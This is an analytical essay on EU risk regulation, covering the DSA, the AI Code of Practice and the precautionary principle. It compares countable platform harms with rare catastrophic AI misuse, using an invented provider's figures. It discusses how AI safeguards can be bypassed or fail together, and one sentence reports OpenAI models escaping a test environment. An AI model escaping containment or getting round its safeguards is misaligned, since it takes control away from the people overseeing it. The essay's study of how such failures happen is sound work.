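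Even if the evidence is good enough, an order to hold back the model is suitable only to the extent that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. If six in ten of them could, the order would remove 40 percent of the risk. At the provider's mean estimate of 1 in 920 a year, that would prevent about 43 of 109 expected deaths.

Whether the order is necessary depends on how the provider wants to release the model. If it plans to publish the model's weights, keeping the model on its own servers is a milder option that leaves room to change course later. If the model already runs only on its servers, account checks and monitoring might prevent about 39 deaths, nine-tenths as many as the order would. On a strict reading, those safeguards are never "equally effective", because they always leave some risk. Preventing four more expected deaths then has to justify depriving every user of the model,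 including doctors and vaccine researchers. That would be difficult unless nobody knew whether the safeguards worked.

The Commission could strengthen its case by limiting the order in time and requiring the provider to run the missing tests, as the 2000 Communication suggests. Eighteen months was a short approval for a fungicide, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so an 18-month hold would in practice ban that model permanently. A three-month order with a fixed date for reviewing the test results would be much easier to defend.

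The provider can still withhold its model voluntarily, since companies are generally free not to sell a product and need no scientific support for that decision.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. He means one that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Every option carries some such risk. If nuclear power is banned, more coal may be burned, and if a new medicine is kept off the market until it is proved safe, people it would have saved may die. The principle therefore forbids both the activity and the ban. In Sunstein's view, people think it favours one option only because they notice some risks and overlook others, for example because a vivid disaster comes to mind more easily than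 a medicine that nobody developed.

Both of the provider's decisions carry risks whichever option it chooses. Releasing the model might help an attacker, but withholding it might delay a vaccine. Recommending diet videos injures some teenagers, but a crude filter hides advice that would have helped others. Applied consistently, the strong precautionary principle would rule out both options in each case.

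EU law uses a weaker precautionary principle, which in cases like Pfizer's permits a restriction without requiring one. Authorities need scientific support, must consider the costs of both acting and not acting, and must review the measure. Neither speculation about a lost vaccine nor speculation about an attack meets the evidence requirement, so neither can be used to block action on the other. Where evidence supports both risks, authorities can weigh them under the principle of proportionality.

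This answers the logical objection, but two difficulties remain. The precautionary principle is sometimes a duty. In 2007 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) annulled the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat because the evidence raised reasonable doubts about its safety. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the principle as an inner limit on the broad discretion of EU institutions. A regulator can therefore lose in court for allowing too much. For a product that needs approval, the regulator can avoid this by refusing approval, but Sunstein says people overlook the risks of refusing.

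The other difficulty is that judges check little. If they intervene only against a manifestly inappropriate measure, a regulator can meet the formal requirement to examine costs with a few sentences about them. For instance, animals without antibiotics in their feed may fall ill more often and need more antibiotics as medicine, which could also encourage resistance. The regulator mostly decides how much weight to give that risk. A Commission official who wanted to hold back the provider's model could likewise write only a few sentences about the vaccine researchers who would lose access to it, and the Commission might still win the case.

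## Rating the risk that remains after safeguards

A company rates each risk before safeguards, which gives the inherent risk, and again once it has chosen its safeguards, which gives the residual risk. Platforms use residual ratings to set priorities, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice make a similar judgement to decide whether they may release an AI model.

### How a rating falls

X gives each risk an inherent score, grades the strength of its safeguards, which it calls controls, and multiplies the two. The grade depends on how well the controls work and on whether staff have documented them, can repeat them and look for harmful posts before anybody reports them. Google estimates its "preparedness" for each risk from its policies, processes, metrics and formal controls, and uses that estimate to work out the residual risk.

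The ratings below for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest come from their 2024 reports, as Watolla compiled them. X's ratings come from its August 2025 report.

| Service and risk | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, child sexual abuse material | tier 5 | tier 2 |
| Facebook, hate speech | tier 4 | tier 2 |
| Facebook, copyright and similar infringement | tier 2 | tier 2 |
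| Instagram, child sexual abuse material | tier 4 | tier 2 |
| Instagram, hate speech | tier 4 | tier 2 |
| Instagram, copyright and similar infringement | tier 2 | tier 1 |
| Pinterest, illegal content | medium | low |
| X, public health and wellbeing | medium | low |
| X, gender-based violence | high | medium |

Facebook rates three kinds of illegal content at different risk tiers before safeguards and at tier 2 after them. It does not give the probability and severity behind the tiers, so a reader can't tell how much harm the safeguards prevent. For child sexual abuse material, the drop from tier 5 to tier 2 would mean that safeguards prevent 99.9 percent of the harm if each tier stood for ten times as much harm as the one below, but 60 percent if harm were proportional to the tier number.

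X graded its controls as "defined" for both of its risks in the table, and both ratings fell by one level. It gave that grade to its controls on gender-based violence although it did not search proactively for nude images posted without consent. Four months later, users began asking X's chatbot Grok to undress women in other people's pictures. X had not launched this feature when it rated the risk, but it noted in the same report that generative AI might make such images more common. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X's 2026 report treats the risk mostly as one from images made elsewhere.

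A rating can also fall because the company has changed how it measures risk. X reported a lower residual risk for elections in 2025 and attributed the drop partly to better controls and partly to "a more refined evaluation".

The example provider, whose figures are all invented, would have the opposite problem, because the bands of its five-by-five risk matrix are so wide that even large cuts in harm would not change the scores. If it multiplied by a grade for controls, as X does, both scores would fall even if nobody had measured how much harm the controls prevented.

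### An inherent risk that nobody observes

Google calls its inherent rating "necessarily a theoretical and high-level estimate", because it has long had safeguards against all these risks. In an earlier report, which Bernard quotes, Google also called the step "imprecise". These descriptions are fair, since nobody has seen today's YouTube without moderation, and a platform that stopped moderating would attract people who wanted to post what it used to remove. Counting what a filter blocks also misses what people never posted because they expected it to be blocked.

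The inherent rating determines how much credit the safeguards get, so a company that sets it too high makes its safeguards look better without changing anything its users see. Google found that its preparedness was generally highest where inherent risk was highest, and concluded that it was allocating resources appropriately. The pattern is weak evidence for that conclusion, since Google produced both ratings and based its review of preparedness on the inherent ones.

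For aggregate harm, a company can measure only the harm that remains after safeguards, because every sample of views comes from a service with its safeguards running. For a rare catastrophe, testing the model without safeguards is easier. Testers can switch them off and see what the model can do, but nobody can count the attacks that the safeguards prevented.

### What auditors could confirm

The DSA's yearly audits are the main outside check on platforms' ratings. In the first round, the audit firm EY found that Google had met its risk assessment duties "in all material respects", but it advised Google to document its scoring well enough for an auditor to repeat it. Bernard infers that EY could not reproduce the scores even from internal documents. Google promised to explain them better in 2025. In its 2025 method, Google lists the factors behind each score and says severity counts for more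 than probability, but it gives no weights, so outsiders still cannot repeat the calculation.

Auditors gave no opinion on the main risk management duties of four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this to guidance from an industry group of audit firms, which reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. So audit opinions are missing where there is most reason for doubt, and no auditor vouched for Facebook's drop from tier 5 to tier 2.

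X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave its opinions despite an open investigation, and these included the only negative opinions on risk management in the first 19 audits. According to Bernard, FTI found that X seemed to judge the effect of its controls only from valid user reports and false positives. User reports are a poor guide to harm because, as Arturo Bejar said of Instagram, hardly anyone who has a bad experience reports it.

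X declined to follow FTI's recommendations while the investigation continued. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. The Commission's newer investigation of X, opened in January 2026 over Grok, also covers auditing obligations, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

Most of the other auditors mainly checked procedure, such as whether a company had documented its process and linked each risk to a safeguard, but they have been firmer about specific duties. KPMG, itself one of the audit firms, found that content moderation duties received the most negative opinions in the second round, especially complaint handling and measures against misuse. Companies rely on safeguards like these when they lower a risk rating, so a negative opinion on one is a reason to raise the rating again.

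Scott and Jahangir report that in the 2026 round, FTI found for the second year running that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives, and FTI rejected the argument. An auditor can easily establish that a safeguard is missing, but a residual rating depends on how much difference an existing safeguard makes, which is harder to establish.

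### Safeguards that hardly anyone uses

Documents from American lawsuits give some idea of that difference. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared these documents with the safeguards that Meta and TikTok list in their DSA reports. Many of the main tools, which include parental controls, screen-time limits and break reminders, were used by fewer than 2 percent of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use a break reminder they had to switch on themselves. TikTok's managers at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5 percent. Many of the documents became public through a filing by school districts that are suing the companies, so the selection may be unflattering, but the adoption figures are the companies' own.

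Suppose the example provider offered a tool that completely protected the minors who used it, and 2 percent of minors switched it on. Harmful views would fall by about 2 percent, from 100 million a year to 98 million, a drop far too small to detect in a sample of 100,000 views. The benefit would probably be even smaller, because the families who set up such tools may not be those whose children are most exposed. Yet a company that counted the tool as a strong control could lower its residual rating by a whole level.

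Other safeguards exist mainly as rules. In 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had no effective measures to enforce its own minimum age of 13, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta breaches EU law by failing to keep children off Facebook*. Counts of what a platform has done can also mislead. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all such videos or only some of them, and an assessor needs to know what share TikTok missed.

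### A filter that the provider can check

Suppose the example provider installs a filter that cuts harmful views by 90 percent, from 100 million a year to 10 million. A sample of 100,000 views would have contained about 100 harmful ones before the filter and would contain about 10 after it. Even allowing for sampling error, the provider can be confident that the cut is at least about 80 percent. If injuries fall in proportion to views, the residual harm is 100 serious injuries a year, or 1 death-equivalent.

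The provider would also notice if the filter broke down. If a faulty update switched it off, a weekly sample of 20,000 views would contain about 20 harmful ones instead of 2. By the end of that week, the fault would have caused about 17 additional serious injuries.

Sampling would miss a failure that the filter and the reviewers share. Reviewers label views by the company's rules, and engineers train the filter on those labels. If teenagers invented new slang for starvation diets, both might classify videos that used it as harmless, and measured prevalence would fall while the real figure rose. The provider could detect this by asking users what they had seen.

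### A safeguard that can fail everywhere at once

The provider relies on refusals, account checks and monitoring to guard against an attack. Suppose that in tests these together block 99 percent of attempts to get dangerous help. This does not necessarily mean that the yearly chance of an attack falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, or that expected deaths fall from 10 a year to 0.1.

That is right only if each attacker tries once. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting through is about 5 percent for someone who tries five times and 63 percent for someone who tries 100 times. Closing the accounts of people who keep trying therefore matters as much as the blocking rate.

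The calculation also assumes that the safeguards always work as they did in the tests. But every user reaches the same model through the same software, so a trick that gets one person past the safeguards will work for others as soon as they hear of it. An update could disable the monitoring, or a thief could copy the model's files and run them with no safeguards at all. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the safeguards fail completely for the whole year. Even if every attacker tries only once, the yearly chance of an attack is then

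0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.00000595

or about 6 in a million. That is six times the estimate without complete failures, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the one year in 20 when nothing is working.

| Invented safeguards | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 in a million | 10 |
| Block 99 percent, never fail completely | 1 in a million | 0.1 |
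| Block 99 percent, 5 percent chance of complete failure | 6 in a million | 0.6 |
| Block 99.9 percent, 5 percent chance of complete failure | 5 in a million | 0.5 |
| Block 99 percent, 1 percent chance of complete failure | 2 in a million | 0.2 |

Raising the blocking rate to 99.9 percent barely reduces the remaining risk, whereas cutting the chance of complete failure to 1 percent removes two-thirds of it. A company that reports only its blocking rate will tend to choose the less effective improvement.

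The provider could run 100,000 test requests today and learn its blocking rate almost exactly, but the tests would not reveal a 5 percent yearly chance of complete failure, because they would all be run while the safeguards were working. By the rule of three, the provider would need 60 years without a complete failure to show from experience alone that such failures occur in fewer than 5 percent of years.

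The provider can, however, limit how long a failure lasts. If it repaired every failure within a week, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 1.1 in a million. This is the main reason content harm is easier to control. With the same 5 percent chance of breaking down, the content filter would add less than one injury a year on average if the provider repaired it within a week, but 45 if nobody noticed for a year. For the attack safeguards, the provider could run automated test attacks every day, although these find only the weaknesses that testers know to look for. The provider could not repair the theft of the model's files, because the thief would keep a working copy.

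Adding a second safeguard reduces risk less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests if the same fault can disable both. Two safeguards that each fail completely in 5 percent of years would fail together in 0.25 percent of years if their failures were unrelated. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures also disabled the other, perhaps because both use the same software to recognise dangerous requests, they would fail together in about 1.2 percent of years.

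### Accepting a risk under the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks providers to decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, rather than to rate residual risk. In its report to the AI Office, a provider must justify that decision, describe the limitations of its safeguards, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This last comparison is close to comparing residual with inherent risk.

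The safety margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests understating what it can do, and people bypassing or disabling the safeguards. The Code does not say how large the margin should be. Suppose the example provider accepts a yearly chance of attack of up to 5 in a million. Its tested figure of 1 in a million would pass even with a threefold margin, but the figure that includes complete failures, 6 in a million, would exceed the limit even without a margin. A threefold margin may well cover errors in measuring the blocking rate. To cover a complete failure, the provider would have to estimate its probability directly or use a margin of more than five.

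Assessors can best consider shared failures when they judge overall risk. The same refusals and account checks guard against help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so one trick for getting around them could raise all three risks at once. Separate assessments of each risk could easily treat that trick as three unlikely events rather than one event with three consequences.

OpenAI tightened safeguards for Astra, and Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4, without being sure that the models had reached a threshold. This left a margin for doubt about what the models could do. Reflection, by contrast, treated a small, inconclusive trial of its model Beam as reassuring. Outsiders find it harder to judge whether a company has left enough margin for its safeguards failing, because the company has good reason to keep secret the ways to defeat them.

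The Code also allows a provider to rely on an earlier assessment. The provider need not give outside evaluators free access to a released model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This saves effort, but if the assessment of the reference model missed a way past the safeguards, the same mistake may carry over to every model the provider compares with it.

### What a "low" rating can mean

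After safeguards, the example provider's content harm is 1 death-equivalent a year and its attack risk is about 0.6 expected deaths. The provider could call both low because each started at 10.

For content harm, a rating of "low" can be based on measurement. The provider could report that 0.01 percent of minors' views last quarter were harmful, with the margin of error and the number of harmful views among the most exposed 1 percent of minors. It should have labelled samples from before and after the filter, and a survey that does not depend on its own labels. Another assessor should be able to reach the same rating from the same data, as EY asked of Google. Even a low rate of harmful views can leave many injuries. If 1 in every 10,000 harmful views caused a serious injury, the top of the plausible range, the remaining 10 million views would cause 1,000 serious injuries a year, as many as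 the provider's central estimate before it installed the filter.

A "low" rating for the attack is a judgement that holds only while the safeguards work, and it also depends on the starting estimate. If the provider uses its average of 1 in 920 instead of 1 in 10,000, the remaining risk is about 6.5 expected deaths a year instead of 0.6. The evidence should include tests with the safeguards on and off, run by outsiders who had enough time to look for a way past all of them at once. The provider should also list the events that could disable its safeguards together, estimate the chance of each, and record how long past failures went unnoticed.

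The Code also requires a statement of the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and platforms could usefully copy this requirement. The example provider might write that its rating lapses if anybody finds a method that gets past every safeguard, or if the model's files leave its servers. X could have attached a similar condition to its medium rating for gender-based violence, so that the rating lapsed as soon as users could alter other people's pictures with AI. The DSA already requires a new assessment before some launches, but a written condition would have made it clear in advance that this launch was one of them.

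## Dividing attention between what can be counted and what cannot

The example provider, whose figures are all invented, can support a low rating for content harm with measurements, but can support a low rating for the attack only with tests and judgement. A regulator with too few staff to examine everything may then focus on content harm because the data on it are better. This is measurability bias, the tendency to give harms more attention because they can be counted.

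The bias can build up even if nobody thinks the attack is unimportant. Suppose the provider starts with equal budgets for the two risks and each year moves a tenth of the attack team's remaining budget to the content team, because only the content team can show results. The content team reports that a filter cut harmful views by 90 percent, while the attack team reports another year without an attack, which would almost certainly have been the case without its work. After seven years the attack team has less than half of its original budget.

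### Numbers in the courtroom

The American law professor Laurence Tribe described the problem in 1971, in an article about probability in criminal trials. Two other scholars had proposed that jurors combine their own suspicions with statistics, such as the share of people whose palm print would match one on a murder weapon. Tribe objected that the number would dwarf "soft variables", the considerations that are hard to quantify. A juror who hears that only one person in a thousand has such a print may forget to ask whether somebody planted the weapon, and so reach a verdict that looks more precise but rests on less of the evidence.

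A juror at least hears the soft evidence. A regulator may never receive it, because companies decide what to record.

### What platforms choose to count

Critics of the DSA's risk reports usually complain that the reports contain too few numbers, so they seem at first to want the opposite of what Tribe wanted. ECNL lists missing metrics, data and evidence among the reports' main faults, and Liberties and EPD want platforms to publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can check whether safeguards work. Companies do count things, but they tend to count what their systems already record, such as posts removed and tools switched on, and these counts may be poor measures of harm.

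*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines one example in detail, TikTok's 2025 report. TikTok accepts that a stream of similar videos can harm someone even if each video follows the platform's rules. Its main safeguard is software that breaks up such streams. TikTok rates the wider category of "Online Engagement Risks" as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, and supports the second rating with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software works on videos that TikTok does not remove. As Isola points out, removal counts can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme.

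*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The review found that the company had left a control group of about 10 percent of users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. TikTok could have compared this group with other users to measure how much the changes reduced repeated exposure, though only by leaving the control group without them. So an easy count can displace a more relevant one even for aggregate harm, where good data exist.

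### What the Commission acted on in 2026

If regulators drift towards countable harms, the Commission's enforcement of the DSA should show it. These were its main steps in 2026 against designated services:

| Date | Company | Subject | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January | X | Grok's sexualised images | proceedings opened |
| February | TikTok | addictive design | preliminary finding |
| 26 March | Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos | minors' access to pornography | preliminary findings |
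| 26 March | Snapchat | protection of minors | investigation opened |
| 10 July | Facebook, Instagram | addictive design | preliminary finding |
| 16 July | X | advert repository and data for researchers | action plan accepted |
| 20 July | AliExpress | illegal products | €550 million fine |
| 24 July | TikTok | safety of minors' accounts | preliminary finding |
| 6 November | TikTok | repeated recommendations | preliminary finding |

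*Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) lists the four July enforcement steps, and HumanXAI (2026) reports those of 26 March. Scam advertising is relevant here mainly because of X's advert repository, which outsiders need in order to search for fraudulent adverts.

Almost every case concerns something that happens to users or customers every day. But the Commission also looked beyond the harms with the best statistics, and in its two TikTok cases it sought better measurements. For the November case its investigators chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. A platform that defines prevalence by its own rules would count none of them. Martin reports that officials spent two and a half years developing their methods of investigation and analysed about 20,000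 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. In February the Commission had also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long people use the app at night and how often they open it, according to *EU says TikTok must disable ‘addictive’ features like infinite scroll*.

TikTok disputes both sets of findings, neither of which is final. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Tech Policy Press, *The EU Wants to Label Addictive Design a Systemic Risk*) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026).

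A preference for breaches that officials can demonstrate explains the record better than a preference for harms they can count. HumanXAI argues that child safety came first partly because failures of age verification are easier to demonstrate. An investigator can open a pornographic site and see whether it asks for proof of age, without knowing how many children have visited. Harm to an election cannot be checked this way, and the case about TikTok and the Romanian vote has produced no findings. The lack of findings is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the case is less than two years old and the Commission took two years to reach its findings on TikTok's addictive design.

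There are also good reasons why no catastrophe appears in the table. ChatGPT became subject to the DSA only at the end of August, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models that same month. The Commission's priorities also depend on more than evidence. In a 2025 survey, more than nine in ten Europeans said they wanted action to protect minors online (European Board for Digital Services, 2026), and the Board made this the first priority of its work plan. A regulator may reasonably follow such a strong public preference, but that preference may itself depend on which harms people can see.

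### The Board's two reports

The DSA requires the Board, in cooperation with the Commission, to identify the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks every year. The first report came out in November 2025 and the second in July 2026. Watolla argues that the first covered only risks that had already materialised, and so gave up the law's aim of anticipating harm. If that were right, it would be strong evidence of measurability bias.

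This is probably a misreading. The sentence Watolla quotes says the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The second report uses the same words after distinguishing the risk of harm from actual harm. The Board seems to mean that it describes possible harms, not those that have already occurred.

Neither report ranks risks, by frequency or by anything else, so neither favours harms because they are countable. The second follows the order of Article 34 and says that its choice of examples implies no ranking. Watolla's other criticism, that the Board summarises what companies and campaign groups wrote instead of assessing it, is well founded. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, adds that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems.

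That dependence affects which risks get attention. The second report has about two pages on public security and about eight on minors and on physical and mental wellbeing. Shops, social networks and pornographic sites wrote most of the underlying assessments, and few of these services could plausibly help anyone start an epidemic. If the Board's next report covers OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT, it will be a better test of how much attention catastrophic risks get.

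### Four risks that are hard to count

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the clearest evidence against a general drift towards countable harms. Of the four systemic risks that its signatories must always assess, only cyber offence has a long record of cases. Non-consensual sexual images are much easier to count, as the Grok case showed, but the Code lets each provider decide whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. Early drafts also required signatories to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, made this optional.

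There is some truth in the defense that other laws already deal with discrimination and abusive images, and that making such images takes no unusually advanced model. But the EU's ban on AI systems that generate them took effect only in December 2026, nearly a year after the burst of Grok images. The drafters had put severity ahead of evidence, which left a gap in protection against a harm that anyone could have counted.

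The Code then brought measurement back by requiring measurable risk tiers, which are easier to set for biology and hacking than for manipulation. Companies' own rules can also favor risks that can be measured. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a category of risk only if it meets several conditions, including that the company can measure it. That version also stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle in other ways. Persuasion may have failed a different condition, that the harm be sudden or irreversible.

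The bias can also affect which safeguards get attention, because a provider can measure its blocking rate far more easily than the chance that all its safeguards fail together.

### Fear of vivid disasters

People can also give a catastrophe too much attention. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, attribute this partly to probability neglect: when an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it is and hardly consider how likely it is.

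They asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of two probabilities and one of two descriptions. The vivid description said that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs. At Harvard, the average answers were:

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Vivid description |
| --- | --- | --- |
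| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $212 |

With the vivid description, the students would pay nearly as much to remove the smaller risk as one ten times as large. That amounts to $212 million for each case of cancer prevented at the lower probability, against $25 million at the higher one. The groups had only 13 to 20 students each, so the exact figures are unreliable. An earlier study by other researchers found the same pattern with electric shocks. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid a painful shock, the typical participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1 percent and $10 when it was 99 percent.

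Zeckhauser and Sunstein think governments behave similarly, and give the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 as an example. The official inquiry expected the radiation released to cause less than one case of cancer, but the accident helped stop construction of new American nuclear plants for 30 years. The coal and oil plants that replaced them surely did more damage to people's health.

A severity-triggered duty also ignores probability, but for a different reason. Legislators adopt such a duty because they do not trust anybody's estimate of the probability, whereas the students ignored a probability that the question gave them. To tell the two apart, one could ask the example provider's directors whether they would change their budget for preventing an attack if good evidence showed that an attack was a hundred times less likely than they had thought. Directors who said no would be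 neglecting the probability, as the students did.

### Deaths that nobody can predict

Zeckhauser and Sunstein also note that people tend to pay too little attention to a risk when no example comes to mind. An engineered pandemic is closer to this case. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that society usually takes more care to prevent deaths whose number it can forecast, such as road deaths, than the same average number of deaths from an event that will probably never happen. They see no ethical reason for the difference. Their paper reports no experiment, but it gives two causes that the example provider illustrates well.

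One cause is that common methods tend to underestimate low probabilities. For example, an estimate based only on the provider's own record of attacks would be zero.

The other cause is that ignoring such risks can be rational for the people who create them. If a life is valued at $10 million, the provider's two risks each do $100 million of harm a year. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that regulators fine the company $1 billion over its content. This costs the owners an average of $50 million a year. An attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and could cost them no more than the company's value, $50 billion, so its average cost to them is at most $5 million a year. The owners have at least ten times as much financial reason to worry about content, although the harm to the public is the same.

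Lipsitch and colleagues add that deaths that look unpredictable to one company may be predictable for a whole society. A society with 1,000 separate hazards like the provider's attack would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one disaster in 30 years. They suggest regulation or compulsory liability insurance, which would make companies pay for a risk before a disaster happens. Insurance would work better for moderate disasters than for the provider's attack, because a loss of $1 trillion is probably more than all the world's reinsurers could pay together.

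The two biases can affect the same risk, so that it gets too little attention before a disaster and too much after one. California's governor proposed tougher AI rules only after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, although existing law was meant to anticipate such events. That response seems sensible, but future warnings may do more harm.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

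Some critics of AI companies instead complain that warnings about human extinction distract the public and legislators from harms AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a cause of immediate problems such as bias, or as a source of benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

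Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that the two concerns do not compete in the public's mind, at least after one reading.

It is much weaker evidence about governments and companies. A person can worry about two things at once, but an official who spends a week on biological weapons can't spend the same week on eating disorders. The DSA enforcement record contains no obvious sign of this distraction, since the Commission brought many of its cases about minors after the Code of Practice made the four severe risks compulsory. The critics have a better example in the Code itself, because its drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list, though drafters can remove a risk for many reasons.

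### Separate budgets, reports, surveys and panels

Separate budgets would stop money from slowly moving from the attack team to the content team, but an equal split would work poorly. The provider's recommendation software costs $30 million a year, and its strongest safeguards against an attack cost $500 million. If the provider divided the $530 million total equally, the content team would have far more than the software costs, and the attack team could not afford its safeguards. A guaranteed minimum for each team would prevent this shift and let the provider spend the rest of the money where it does the most good.

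EU law already requires separate reports from platforms and AI model providers. Platforms must publish theirs, but most of a model provider's report stays with the AI Office, so journalists and members of the European Parliament can press the Commission about TikTok far more easily than about a biological threat. Providers could reduce this imbalance by publishing their estimated range for each severe risk and the kinds of evidence behind it, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

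Among widespread harms, user surveys help correct the bias toward those that are easy to count, but they don't help assess the risk of an attack that causes a pandemic. Recital 90 of the DSA asks companies to test their assumptions with the groups most affected, using methods such as surveys and focus groups. Companies can ask teenagers what they saw last week, but they can't survey the future victims of a pandemic because no one knows who they will be.

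Expert panels are the nearest substitute, and they can suffer from both probability neglect and inattention. A regulator could test for probability neglect by giving half of a panel a dry account of a scenario and the other half a vivid one. If the estimates differed, the difference would be at least partly due to the wording. Teaching people to multiply probability by severity may not be enough. In one study in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 10 to 15 minutes of training in this reasoning did not change how highly members of the public prioritised preventing extinction. Officials might learn more from longer practice. Zeckhauser and Sunstein would instead rely on institutions, particularly a general requirement to weigh costs against benefits using the best available probabilities. They expect this to block excessive precautions and prompt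 some that the public would never have demanded.

### Who decides what deserves attention

Each of these remedies leaves somebody to choose the minimum budget, the survey questions or the members of the panel. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, by the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, centres on who makes such choices. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act never mention disinformation, but officials, researchers and campaign groups agree that it is one of the main risks the Act covers. They agreed on this while scientists still disagreed about how common disinformation is and whether it changes anyone's vote. Griffin argues that disinformation received attention because an expert community had spent years discussing it, rather than because anyone had shown it to be the largest harm.

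Companies have an advantage in such discussions, because everyone else depends on the data they produce. Griffin also warns that the language of risk can make a conflict over values look like a technical problem. Deciding how many officials should work on children's feeds and how many on engineered pandemics is partly such a conflict. Experts can estimate the two harms, but they have no special authority to decide how much a child's lasting injury matters compared with a small chance of mass death.

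The groups affected by how the Commission divides its attention are not equally able to argue their case. Parents, charities and some of the injured teenagers campaign against content harm, and they deserve a hearing. Specialists speak for the potential victims of a pandemic, and some of those specialists work for the companies that build the models. The Commission could make its choice easier to contest by publishing each year how many staff work on each kind of risk and why. Members of the European Parliament could then object to the division, instead of having to infer it from the cases the Commission brings.
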